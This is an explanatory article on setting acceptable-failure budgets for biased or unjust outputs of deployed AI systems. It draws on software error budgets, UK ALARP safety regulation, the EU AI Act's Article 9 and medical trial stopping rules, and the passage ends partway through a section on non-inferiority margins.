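# Acceptable-failure budgets for ethical harms in deployed AI

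## What is an acceptable-failure budget, and what counts as an ethical harm?

An acceptable-failure budget is a stated limit on how often a deployed AI system may produce a biased, harmful or unjust result before its operator has to act. For example, a benefits agency might allow its fraud-screening software to wrongly flag at most 1 in 200 honest claimants in a quarter, and suspend the software if it exceeds that rate. The idea comes from software engineering, where teams set similar limits on downtime. Safety regulation, medicine and anti-discrimination law also use numerical limits. Organisations that run AI systems publish failure rates more often than they publish limits, and readers can easily mistake one for the other.

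### The error budget in software engineering

Site reliability engineering is the discipline of keeping large online services running. Google's *Introduction* to its book on the subject claims that 100% is the wrong reliability target for almost everything, with exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. Home wifi, laptops and power supplies sometimes fail, so a user cannot tell a service that works 99.999% of the time from a perfect one, and the last fraction of a percent takes enormous effort. The business therefore picks a target below 100%, and the error budget is 100% minus that target. A 99.9% target leaves a budget of 0.1%, which is 43.2 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, according to Google's *Availability Table*.

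Google mostly counts failed requests rather than minutes of downtime, because its services are almost never down everywhere at once. In an example from Google's *Embracing Risk*, a service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a 99.99% target may fail 250 of them. Product managers set the target for the quarter, a monitoring system measures performance, and the difference between the two is the remaining budget. Developers may release new versions of the software until the budget runs out, at which point releases stop and work shifts to testing and repair. The rule is meant to settle a recurring conflict between developers, who are rewarded for shipping features, and reliability engineers, who are rewarded for preventing outages.

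*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is a sample policy for an imaginary game service. If the service has a 99.9% target and receives a million requests in four weeks, its budget is 1,000 errors. If errors exceed the budget, the team halts every change except top-priority fixes and security patches until the service is back within its target. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must hold a formal review. Disputes about the calculation go to the chief technology officer.

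Two habits of thought come with this scheme. Errors are interchangeable: in GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets*, the public rulebook of a software company, 30 slow requests in one part of the product cost exactly as much as 30 in another. And a team that stays under its limit owes nothing more. GitLab's instruction for that case is to understand the spending, with "no further action required". (Safety regulators often ask for more, a duty to keep reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.)

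### What changes when the failure falls on a person

The same arithmetic applies to an AI system, but the reasons for tolerating failures mostly do not. A user whose page fails to load can try again, usually succeeds, and benefits from the new features that accepting some risk made possible. A tenant whom a screening model wrongly rejects can't get a new decision just by trying again, may never learn that the rejection was a mistake, and gains little from the landlord's faster paperwork. Google's case against aiming for 100% also depends on users not noticing the last few failures among other problems such as bad wifi, whereas a tenant will notice being refused a home.

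Ethical harms are also less interchangeable than failed requests. If 250 requests fail in a day and the failures hit users at random, each affected user loses a few seconds. If a chatbot gives 250 racist answers in a day, all to users from one ethnic group, that day is worse, even if the error rate is the same 0.01%.

Reliability engineers already make a similar exception. Google compares a contacts application that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. Even if both faults produce the same number of errors, the leak justifies taking the whole service down during the investigation. So the founding literature on error budgets already includes a class of failure that warrants a response regardless of how many errors have accumulated.

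A loss also differs from a wrong. A loss leaves someone worse off in money, time or opportunity, while a wrong violates what others owe that person and may involve little or no loss. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) collects rival accounts of what makes discrimination wrong. Alexander points to regarding another person as having lesser moral worth, Réaume to the violation of dignity, Raz and Gardner to the violation of autonomy, and Solanke to stigma. On any of these accounts, an applicant whom a landlord's model rejects because of her ethnicity has a complaint even if she finds a better flat the next day.

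*Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) discusses a more sweeping objection. On one popular view, judging a person by a statistical generalisation about a group fails to treat that person as an individual, even if the generalisation is true. If so, correct predictions are suspect too, and a budget that counts only errors misses much of the problem. The paper also notes that critics have found this objection surprisingly hard to state coherently, which weakens it as a case against all prediction. Even so, a budget doesn't count any injustice that its definition of failure omits.

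### Defining ethical harm

An ethical harm is a biased, harmful or unjust output or decision, rather than an outage or a merely inaccurate answer. A hiring tool gives a biased result if it ranks equally qualified applicants lower when their names sound foreign. A chatbot gives a harmful one if it encourages a user to act on suicidal thoughts. A benefits system makes an unjust decision if it cuts off an eligible family without evidence. A chatbot that gets the date of a battle wrong is only inaccurate. The setting also matters, because a translation error that is minor in a holiday brochure may be an injustice in an asylum file.

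The field has no settled definition of harm. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, observe that writers on machine learning use "harm", "failure" and "risk" without agreeing on what the terms mean or how they relate. Their examples of adverse impacts include unequal allocation of resources and the entrenchment of social inequality. *AgentDoG* (2026), which classifies the harms that AI agents can do, makes a distinction similar to the one above. It puts unjust or biased outcomes and demeaning stereotypes in one category and incorrect analysis and poor performance in another.

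The nearest thing to an official definition comes from *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), the British Standards Institution (BSI) guide to robot ethics known as BS 8611. It defined ethical harm as "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being", as quoted in Winfield and Winkle's *RoboTed* (2020). An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm, and ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. BSI withdrew that edition in March 2023. The current edition, which BSI (2023) describes as guidance for the whole life of a robot, still treats ethical hazards as broader than physical ones and includes psychological and social hazards.

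The 2016 definition is both too broad and too narrow for budgeting. Winfield and Winkle apply it to an imaginary robot teddy bear and list hazards ranging from a child's addiction to the toy to parts that can't be recycled. The list is a sensible checklist for a designer, but much of it doesn't describe failures that can be counted. They grade each risk high, medium or low, and they note that no agreed measures exist for hazards such as placing too much trust in a robot. The definition is also too narrow because it concerns well-being. Only the word "societal" extends it to the applicant who suffers discrimination and then finds a better flat.

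### False positives, false negatives and base rates

Even a well-defined harm can be measured by several rates, and a system can look excellent or dreadful depending on which one is used. Suppose a fraud screen examines 10,000 benefit claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of cases that have the property the system looks for, is 1%. The screen catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

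| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 | 495 (false positives) | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 495 people under false suspicion are 5% of honest claimants but 85% of everyone the screen flags. An agency that wants to reassure the public will prefer the first figure. If the base rate of fraud rises to 10% and the software stays the same, the screen flags 900 fraudulent claims and 450 honest ones, so the share of flags that are wrong drops to 33%. The same system can therefore meet a limit on that share in one town and exceed it in the next simply because their fraud rates differ.

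A limit on total errors would be even worse. At the 1% base rate, the screen makes 505 mistakes, while a useless screen that flagged nobody would make only 100.

The two kinds of error also harm different people. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019) describes a survey that asked respondents which of three courtroom algorithms was morally preferable. In the survey's scenario, a defendant wrongly predicted to reoffend may unjustly serve at least a year in prison. A defendant wrongly predicted not to reoffend goes free and may commit a serious crime that prison would have prevented, harming a victim who never appeared in the data.

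The terms "positive" and "false positive" can also mislead. In the fraud screen, a positive is bad for the claimant. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) defines a positive from the standpoint of the person awaiting the decision, so a positive is a favourable outcome and a false positive is a benefit the person should not have received. Two agencies could therefore both promise to cap false positives yet protect opposite groups of people, so a budget should specify in words who suffers the error.

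### The parts of a complete budget

A complete budget has eight parts. GitLab's version for software has most of them, and the right-hand column gives an invented equivalent for the fraud screen.

| Part | GitLab's error budget | Fraud screen (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm defined | Server errors, failed background jobs, slow responses | Flagging an honest claim |
| Denominator | All measured operations | All honest claims |
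| Rate | 0.05%, which GitLab converts to 20 minutes | 0.5% |
| Period | 28 days | One quarter |
| Groups covered | No groups of users; one limit for each product team | All claimants, and each nationality separately |
| Rule for uncertainty | None given | The limit applies to the upper end of the estimate's margin of error |
| Consequence of overspending | Reliability work comes before new features | The agency suspends automatic flagging |
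| Person responsible | Product managers keep to the limit; infrastructure managers set it | A named director |

If all the claims in the earlier table arrived in one quarter, the budget would allow about 50 false accusations, but the screen would have made 495.

An ethical budget has to account for uncertainty and groups, which GitLab's can leave out. A server error is recorded in a log, but someone has to judge whether a refusal was unjust, usually from a sample of cases, and they will get some of those judgments wrong. Groups matter because a system can stay within an overall limit while one small group suffers most of the failures. *CENTRY* (2026) has the same gap. It proposes a "risk budget" for AI systems that adds together separate allowances for data, hardware and models. Its central condition is that total risk stay below the total allowance, and a system can meet that condition even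 when the risk from its model far exceeds the model's allowance.

*CENTRY* also requires the organisation to check that the use is permitted before starting any of the eight parts. The EU's AI Act prohibits some AI systems outright, and no failure rate, however low, would make those permissible.

Some engineers have begun to write such budgets. Gajjala (2026), in *Building SRE Error Budgets for AI/ML Workloads*, describes a financial company's fraud-detection system with a "fairness budget" that requires false positive rates to differ by less than three percentage points between types of merchant. Machine-learning, product and legal staff own the limit jointly, and if a breach is bad enough, the system stops making predictions for the groups concerned. This is one practitioner's account, and it offers no evidence that merchants fared better. It does show that the choice of what to measure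 matters. Limiting the gap in false positive rates between groups does not cap the rate itself, so a system that wrongly flagged 40% of one kind of merchant and 42% of another would pass.

### Budgets, targets, thresholds and published rates

A performance target becomes a budget when missing it has a consequence. Google's *Implementing SLOs* (a service level objective, or SLO, is a reliability target) lists four prerequisites: everyone with a stake in the service has approved the target, the people responsible for meeting it agree that they can, the organisation has committed in a written policy to act on the budget, and there is a process for refining the target. Without these, according to the chapter, the figure is just another reporting metric.

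Much work on AI fairness stops short of that point. *AgentSLA* (2025), a proposal for service agreements covering AI agents, includes fairness ratios from tests for racism and religious bias among its quality measures. Such a ratio becomes a limit only when a contract adds a maximum and a penalty. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025) defines a fairness requirement as an explicit, context-dependent and verifiable statement of how a system should treat people equitably. It finds that organisations apply these requirements unevenly and often treat fairness as an afterthought.

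Many classifiers score each case and act on those above a set value, called the decision threshold. Raising the threshold for the fraud screen would spare some honest claimants but let more fraud through. The budget defines which results are tolerable, and adjusting the threshold is one way an operator can stay within it.

A published rate is a measured or forecast failure rate that an organisation discloses without saying what rate would be too high. "Our model gives a harmful answer in 0.1% of conversations" is a published rate. It becomes a budget only if the organisation adds that it would withdraw the model at, say, 0.2%.

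### Implicit budgets

An operator that sets no limit on a system's errors but keeps it in use is tolerating errors at the current rate, knowingly or not, and that rate is an implicit budget. The agency in the example could be tolerating 495 false accusations without ever having discussed them. Google describes a similar situation in software. Before error budgets, teams balanced risk against effort informally, and they could rarely prove that the balance they reached was the best one rather than just a product of the engineers' negotiating skills.

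This is a good reason to write the number down, since errors occur whether or not anyone names a rate, but it gives little support for the number itself. An operator who keeps using a system with a 5% error rate may never have weighed that rate against the alternatives, and might keep using the system at 6%. The operator may not even have measured the rate, and the people affected by the errors may not know about them or be able to object.

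Even if most people understood a risk and tolerated it, that would not settle whether the risk is ethically acceptable. Taebi, in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, argues that policymakers who look only at whether the public accepts a risky technology can overlook important ethical aspects of the risk, especially where it crosses borders or falls on later generations. Surveys and observation can show whether people tolerate a risk, but whether they should have to is a moral question that we cannot answer from a failure rate.

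Some exposure to risk is justifiable. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives the example of driving to the shops, which puts others at risk but is permissible if the driver takes care. But the paper treats it as an open research question whether any level of residual risk (the risk that remains after all protective measures) is tolerable for psychological harm, invasion of privacy, discriminatory bias and economic exclusion, and what that level would be.

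## How do safety regulators decide how much harm is tolerable?

Since the late 1980s, British regulators have limited physical harm by setting a ceiling on anyone's yearly risk of death. Below that ceiling they apply ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the duty to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The duty matters far more in practice than the ceiling, and several writers on the EU's AI Act want to apply it to AI.

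### Gross disproportion

The "reasonably practicable" test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision. A mine roadway had given way and killed a man named Edwards, and the Coal Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in its mines. The court answered that the Board had to shore up only the roadways that needed it, which meant finding out which ones those were. Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and escapes liability only by showing "a gross disproportion between them".

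Parliament later used the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplaces in Great Britain, still follows Asquith's definition. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, stresses that this test differs from an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. The operator must adopt a precaution unless it can show that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate, so a measure can cost more than the harm it prevents and still be compulsory.

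Most decisions require no formal calculation. An operator first compares its precautions with recognised good practice, the standards HSE has accepted as satisfying the law. If good practice doesn't settle the matter, as with a new technology, the operator asks what more it could do and compares the risk with the sacrifice, often by common sense. It must make a cheap change that removes a large risk, but need not make a very expensive one that makes only a marginal difference. As extreme examples, HSE contrasts spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees with spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. Only unclear cases between these extremes call for a formal cost-benefit analysis, which converts both the risk and the sacrifice into money.

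HSE tells its staff that, under ALARP, people will sometimes come to harm even when an operator has done everything the law requires, and calls this an uncomfortable but inescapable thought. The duty also does not become stricter indefinitely. An employer need not match the stricter standards that a few competitors have chosen, and may not have to bring old equipment up to modern standards.

### Three regions of risk

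The numerical limits grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to HSE, the inquiry's inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that it publish guidelines on tolerable risk because "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets out the resulting framework for all kinds of hazards.

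| Region | Yearly risk of death, workers | Yearly risk of death, public | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The operator must reduce the risk or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | The operator must reduce the risk until further sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate |
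| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually asks for nothing more, but the legal duty remains |

The figures are guidelines and cover only the risk of death. The stricter ceiling for the public protects people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". When an algorithm screens benefits claimants for fraud, their position is closer to that of the public than to that of workers.

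HSE combined a ceiling on individual risk with cost-benefit analysis because each has a weakness on its own. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't limit how much one person may have to bear for the sake of everyone else. A ceiling does, but regulators who rely on it alone tend to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases.

HSE says that in practice these limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work and 1 in 21,000 in construction, so even in these dangerous industries the risk was less than a tenth of the limit for workers. The pressure to improve came from the duty to keep reducing risks that were already below the limit. If the benefits agency in the earlier example wrongly flagged 0.4% of honest claimants against a limit of 0.5%, GitLab's rule would require nothing more, but under ALARP the agency would still have to adopt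 any fix whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent.

A low average risk doesn't always satisfy HSE either. In the late 1990s gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Great Britain, which is below the "broadly acceptable" line. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some landlords were avoiding cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began to license commercial adventure activities even though the historic risk was low. HSE also judges disasters at major industrial sites separately, treating an accident that would kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. So safety regulators already accept that the same number of harms can matter more when they happen together, or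 when someone else's carelessness exposes people to them.

### Limits at nuclear sites

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has turned the three regions into nine numerical targets. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains that a Basic Safety Level marks the boundary of the unacceptable region and a Basic Safety Objective that of the broadly acceptable one. The region between them is "tolerable", which ONR stresses is different from "acceptable". People live with a tolerable risk for the sake of some benefit and expect the operator to keep reducing it.

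Only some of these numbers are law. Regulations limit radiation doses, and in 2002 the yearly limits were 20 millisieverts for an adult worker and 1 millisievert for a member of the public (Hansard, 2002). The other targets are policy for inspectors, but if a facility exceeds a Basic Safety Level, ONR considers shutting it down. ONR lets it continue only if the operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term, and expects a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible. The Basic Safety Levels are therefore closer to failure budgets than HSE's general figures are, because each combines a stated maximum with a response to exceeding it.

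The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) normally calculates individual risk for a hypothetical person with high exposure, such as someone who lives on the site boundary, rather than for the average citizen. This approach carries over to AI quite well. For example, a limit on false fraud flags could apply to the nationality with the highest rate of false flags.

ONR does not use the numerical framework for security, because past frequencies are a poor guide to the planned actions of an intelligent adversary. Chatbots have a similar problem, because the share of their answers that are harmful depends partly on how many users are trying to provoke harmful answers and how hard they try.

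A numerical target can also influence regulators more than anyone intended. ONR's inspectors generally stop seeking improvements once a site meets a Basic Safety Objective. For the public's radiation dose, that objective is 0.02 millisieverts a year, a fiftieth of the 1 millisievert limit and less than 1% of the average person's dose from all sources. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) argues that this figure leads regulators to demand expensive upgrades that have no health benefit. Stop Sizewell C's *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) argues that nuclear regulation is generally proportionate already, and that claims to the contrary help politicians weaken legal safeguards. ONR consulted on revised principles between July and September 2026 and expected to publish them in December, according to Burges Salmon's *ONR launches consultation on updated Safety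 Assessment Principles* (2026).

### One measure, two answers

Suppose a £600,000 safety system would remove a 20% chance of one death over a chemical plant's life. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, so the system's benefit is about £200,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it.

ALARP multiplies the benefit by a "disproportion factor" before comparing it with the cost. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, states that the operator may reject a measure if its cost divided by its benefit is greater than this factor. Here the ratio is 3. The plant must therefore fit the system if the factor is 5, which sets the cost limit at £1 million, but may decline if the factor is 2, which lowers the limit to £400,000.

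The estimate of harm matters just as much. If the chance of a death is 10%, the benefit falls to £100,000, the ratio of cost to benefit rises to 6, and the operator may decline the safety measure even with a factor of 5. HSE therefore wants operators to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes.

There is no fixed factor for deciding when a cost is grossly disproportionate. HSE says the courts have given no authoritative guidance, and it has no formula of its own. The operator argues its case and an inspector judges it, and if the dispute ends in a prosecution, a court decides. Nuclear inspectors start from the factors HSE gave the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. At a factor of 3, the cost of the safety system is exactly at the threshold for gross disproportion.

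Some lawyers doubt that the disproportion should have to be gross. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* notes that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the 1974 Act. In a later case, *Quantum v Baker*, the court described the test as "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* quotes that remark when discussing a 2025 government taskforce, which recommended asking only whether a measure is proportionate. In its response of March 2026, the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry and aimed to finish by the end of the year. Operators had by then worked with the phrase for 77 years without an agreed number to define it, and AI regulation that copies ALARP will have the same gap.

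### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 9 requires the provider, the company that develops such a system or sells it under its own name, to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. The provider must eliminate or reduce those risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development. It must then control any risks it cannot eliminate and inform the organisations that use the system. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

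Article 9 also requires providers to test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand, but it does not prescribe the thresholds. Standards bodies are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. A provider could turn a threshold into a failure budget by continuing to apply it after release and committing to act if the system exceeded it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). So nobody has had to comply with Article 9 yet, and arguments about its meaning rest on its wording and history.

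The European Commission's original 2021 proposal was stricter, requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued that this was unworkable. A provider can always add one more safeguard, and the phrase doesn't specify where to stop.

Their evidence comes from medical devices, where EU law uses the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers read it as something like ALARP, and the revised European version excluded economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients who wanted to consider costs to do so in a separate document. The evidence is a handful of industry documents rather than a study of how manufacturers behaved. Still,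 it seems plausible that companies forbidden to consider cost will still consider it privately.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino also doubted that the "state of the art" could be the stopping point, as it is for medical devices, because the phrase seems to mean little more than current good practice in the industry. In AI, that could let the largest companies decide how much precaution is enough. They noted that Google had just announced it would "recalibrate" its acceptable level of AI risk to keep up with OpenAI.

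They preferred the standard of reasonableness used in negligence law. It considers how likely and how severe a harm is, what a precaution costs, and how much the precaution would reduce the usefulness of the activity. We could prevent most road deaths by driving at 5 km per hour, but few people would call that reasonable. Under the same standard, a system should stay off the market if its risks are still too high for its benefits after every feasible precaution.

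The weak point, as they acknowledged, is that engineers would have to make value judgements that even judges find difficult, while working for companies that gain by choosing the cheaper option when in doubt. They therefore wanted regulators and affected groups to help decide what is acceptable, and the comparison to be weighted towards caution. They suggested that ALARP might be a compromise that already had this weighting.

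The final Act moved only part of the way towards them. It replaced "possible" with the European Parliament's wording, "technically feasible". As the member states' governments had proposed, it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. But lawmakers left out Parliament's proposals that residual risk be "reasonably" judged acceptable and that providers weigh risk measures against the system's benefits. Article 9 refers to an "appropriate balance" in implementing measures but never mentions cost. Read literally, it would require a provider to adopt a technically feasible £600,000 safeguard that averts £200,000 of harm, without applying a disproportion factor.

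Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) avoids this result by reading ALARP into the text, so that providers must minimise risk until further reduction "would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits". Those words do not appear in Article 9, and the supporting footnote cites a paper on investment risk. Teichmann also treats "as far as possible" as equivalent to ALARP, the reading that the Commission rejected for medical devices. For now, this is a proposal about how to interpret the Act, though a court may reach a similar interpretation because the literal reading has the problem that Fraser and Bello y Villarino described.

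In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues draw a broader parallel based on drafts of the Act. They place banned uses in ALARP's unacceptable region, high-risk and limited-risk systems in the tolerable region, and minimal-risk systems in the broadly acceptable region. The parallel is loose, because HSE's regions depend on the size of a risk, whereas the Act's tiers depend mainly on what a system is for. A hiring tool can be in the high-risk tier whether it wrongly rejects 1 applicant in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

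Novelli and colleagues also note that the Commission once challenged Britain's "reasonably practicable" test before the EU's Court of Justice, arguing that it breached EU law on workplace safety. The court dismissed the case in 2007 without deciding whether ALARP was compatible with that law, so the ruling does little to support either side of the argument over Article 9.

### ALARP without a price on the harm

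When a case is close enough to need a formal analysis, ALARP compares two sums of money, so the harm needs a price. HSE's official figure for a death is £1 million, which is the value of reducing risk, not the worth of a particular person's life or compensation for losing it. If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. HSE prices many other injuries by how society rates them relative to death, and the UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends wider use of such values for death and other harms.

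Discrimination and indignity have no comparable official value. Employment tribunals award money to victims of discrimination, but that is compensation, which HSE keeps separate from the value of prevention. Asking the public what they would pay to avoid these harms doesn't work well either. Most people in a majority group face little risk that a landlord's model will reject them for their ethnicity, so the average answer would mostly reflect what avoiding the harm is worth to people unlikely to suffer it. Some critics would also deny that anyone may trade away the right to equal treatment for money.

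One reply is that ALARP can be useful without putting a price on harm, as a duty to search for better options. HSE's guidance partly supports this. HSE accepts that many comparisons can be qualitative, and it presumes that the operator will adopt a measure unless there is a good reason not to. ONR likewise expects an operator to start from the present situation and consider what more it could do. The procedure doesn't depend on the kind of harm, so it could also apply to discrimination, though neither regulator had that in mind. An operator would list the available changes to its system, estimate how many people each would spare from harm and what it would cost, and justify in writing every change it declined to make.

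In the earlier example, the fraud screen flagged 585 claims in a quarter, and 495 of them were honest. Suppose a caseworker could check each flag for £20 before the agency acted on it, and these checks would clear 400 of the honest claimants. The checks would cost £11,700, or about £29 for each false accusation avoided. The agency should clearly pay for them, even without an official value of dignity. The checks would still leave 95 false accusations, nearly twice what the 0.5% limit allows, so the agency would also have to suspend automatic flagging. The limit is needed as well as the duty to search, because an agency could adopt every reasonable improvement and still wrong too many people.

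The reply is weaker once the cheap options run out. Suppose the only improvement left would cost £2 million and spare five more people a false accusation. An agency that declines it has decided that sparing one person is not worth £400,000, even if it never recorded that figure. Reasonable people might agree with that decision, but the claimants have had no say in it.

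## How does medicine set limits on adverse events, and what carries over to AI?

Medical researchers decide how much harm they will tolerate before a trial begins, and they usually need the agreement of the people who will bear the risk. Early cancer trials have a target rate of severe side effects. Large trials often have stopping boundaries, and trials of cheaper or easier treatments have a margin for how much worse the new treatment may be than the old one. Swedish researchers have applied such a margin to an AI system that helps radiologists read mammograms.

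### Toxicity targets in early cancer trials

The first trials of a cancer drug usually aim to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate. Researchers list in advance the side effects that count as "dose-limiting toxicity", then look for the dose at which the probability of such toxicity equals a target, usually around 20–33%, according to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*. No safety regulator would accept that rate for factory workers, but cancer patients may accept it because they are already seriously ill, the drug might help them, and a dose too weak to harm anyone may also be too weak to treat the disease.

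The most common method is the "3+3" design, whose steps appear in *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*:

1. Treat three patients at the same dose.
2. If none of them has dose-limiting toxicity, give the next three patients a higher dose.
3. If one of them does, treat three more at the same dose, and go up only if none of the new three has it.
4. If two or more patients at a dose have it, stop. The maximum tolerated dose is the one below.

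If the true rate of severe toxicity at a dose is *p*, the chance that none of the three patients has it is (1 − *p*)³, and the chance that exactly one does is 3*p*(1 − *p*)². In the second case, none of the next three patients can have it if the dose is to increase, so the overall chance of moving to a higher dose is (1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³. At a true rate of 10%, this is 0.729 + 0.243 × 0.729, or about 91%. At 33%, it is 0.301 + 0.444 × 0.301, or about 43%.

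| True rate of severe toxicity | Chance of moving to a higher dose |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 33% | 43% |
| 50% | 17% |

So a dose that severely harms a third of patients has more than a 40% chance of passing. The trial also can't confirm that the dose it selects meets the target. If one of six patients has severe toxicity, *AplusB* calculates that the true rate could plausibly be anything from 0.4% to 64%. In that paper's example of four doses with true rates of 5%, 10%, 33% and 60%, the design picks the dose with the 10% rate about half the time.

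Doctors can accept such a crude rule because it exposes only a few patients before each decision. *A phase I study of pazopanib in combination with escalating doses* (Chow, Santana-Davila and colleagues, 2017) tested pazopanib with radioactive iodine in people with thyroid cancer. The first patient developed an irregular heartbeat and severe fatigue, so the researchers enlarged the first group from three to six. They abandoned the combination after slow recruitment and further severe toxicity, this time to the blood. Every patient had signed a consent form. The definition of toxicity mattered here too, because it excluded even severe nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea.

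An AI operator can copy this gradual exposure by releasing a system to one group of users at a time, but the groups must be far larger. If a benefits agency tried the fraud screen from the earlier example on six honest claimants, the screen would have a 74% chance of flagging none of them, even though its error rate is ten times the agency's limit.

### Stopping boundaries and monitoring boards

In a large trial, harm may emerge only after years, and the researchers may be reluctant to see it. Many sponsors therefore appoint a data monitoring committee, a group of experts who regularly review the results. Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains that the committee recommends to the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

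One such committee oversaw a US government trial of hormone therapy, part of the Women's Health Initiative. The trial tested whether oestrogen plus progestin would prevent heart disease in 16,608 postmenopausal women, and breast cancer was the main safety concern. *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the committee drew up its rules. Statisticians invented interim results with different mixtures of benefit and harm, and each committee member indicated whether they would stop the trial, would continue it or could not decide. The statisticians then wrote boundaries to match those judgements. The committee formally approved the plan in early 1998, after its first official look at the data, but it had been nearly final for a year.

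The board planned to examine the results every six months. Each review is another opportunity to mistake chance for a real effect, so the stopping boundaries required very strong evidence at first and less later. They also required less evidence of harm than of benefit, allowing a 10% chance of a false alarm about harm but only a 5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit. The board wanted this difference because the volunteers were apparently healthy and it wanted to protect them. It would consider stopping for harm only if one disease crossed its boundary and an index of all the monitored diseases also pointed towards overall harm.

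The plan's designers expected hormones to act slowly, so they gave little weight to events in the first years, which meant the plan could miss early harm. In 1998, results from a different trial showed more heart disease in the first year of treatment, and the board asked to see unweighted figures as well. By early 2000, the unweighted figures suggested more heart disease and strokes among women taking hormones, though neither disease had crossed its boundary. The board recommended continuing the trial but telling the participants, and the investigators told them in 2000 and again in 2001.

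In 2002, the test statistic for breast cancer, which measures how far the difference between the groups is from zero, reached −3.19, past its limit of −2.32. The board unanimously recommended stopping the trial, which ended about three years early. For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there were 8 more invasive breast cancers, 7 more heart attacks and 8 more strokes than among women not taking them, according to NIH's *NHLBI Stops Trial of Estrogen Plus Progestin* (2002).

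A boundary of this kind sets how strong the evidence of harm must be to trigger action, whereas a failure budget sets how much harm is acceptable. The plan never specified how many extra cancers were too many, and in a trial ten times larger, a much smaller excess would have crossed the same line. An AI operator with millions of decisions on record could detect tiny differences between groups, so it would need to set both the amount of harm it will tolerate and the strength of evidence that triggers action. It could also copy the board's asymmetry by requiring less evidence to suspend a system than to expand it.

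### The non-inferiority margin

A new treatment that is slightly less effective than the existing one can still be worth using if it is cheaper, gentler or quicker. Before a non-inferiority trial, researchers set a margin, the largest amount by which the new treatment may be worse and still pass. The treatment passes only if even the worst value in the confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) is within that margin.

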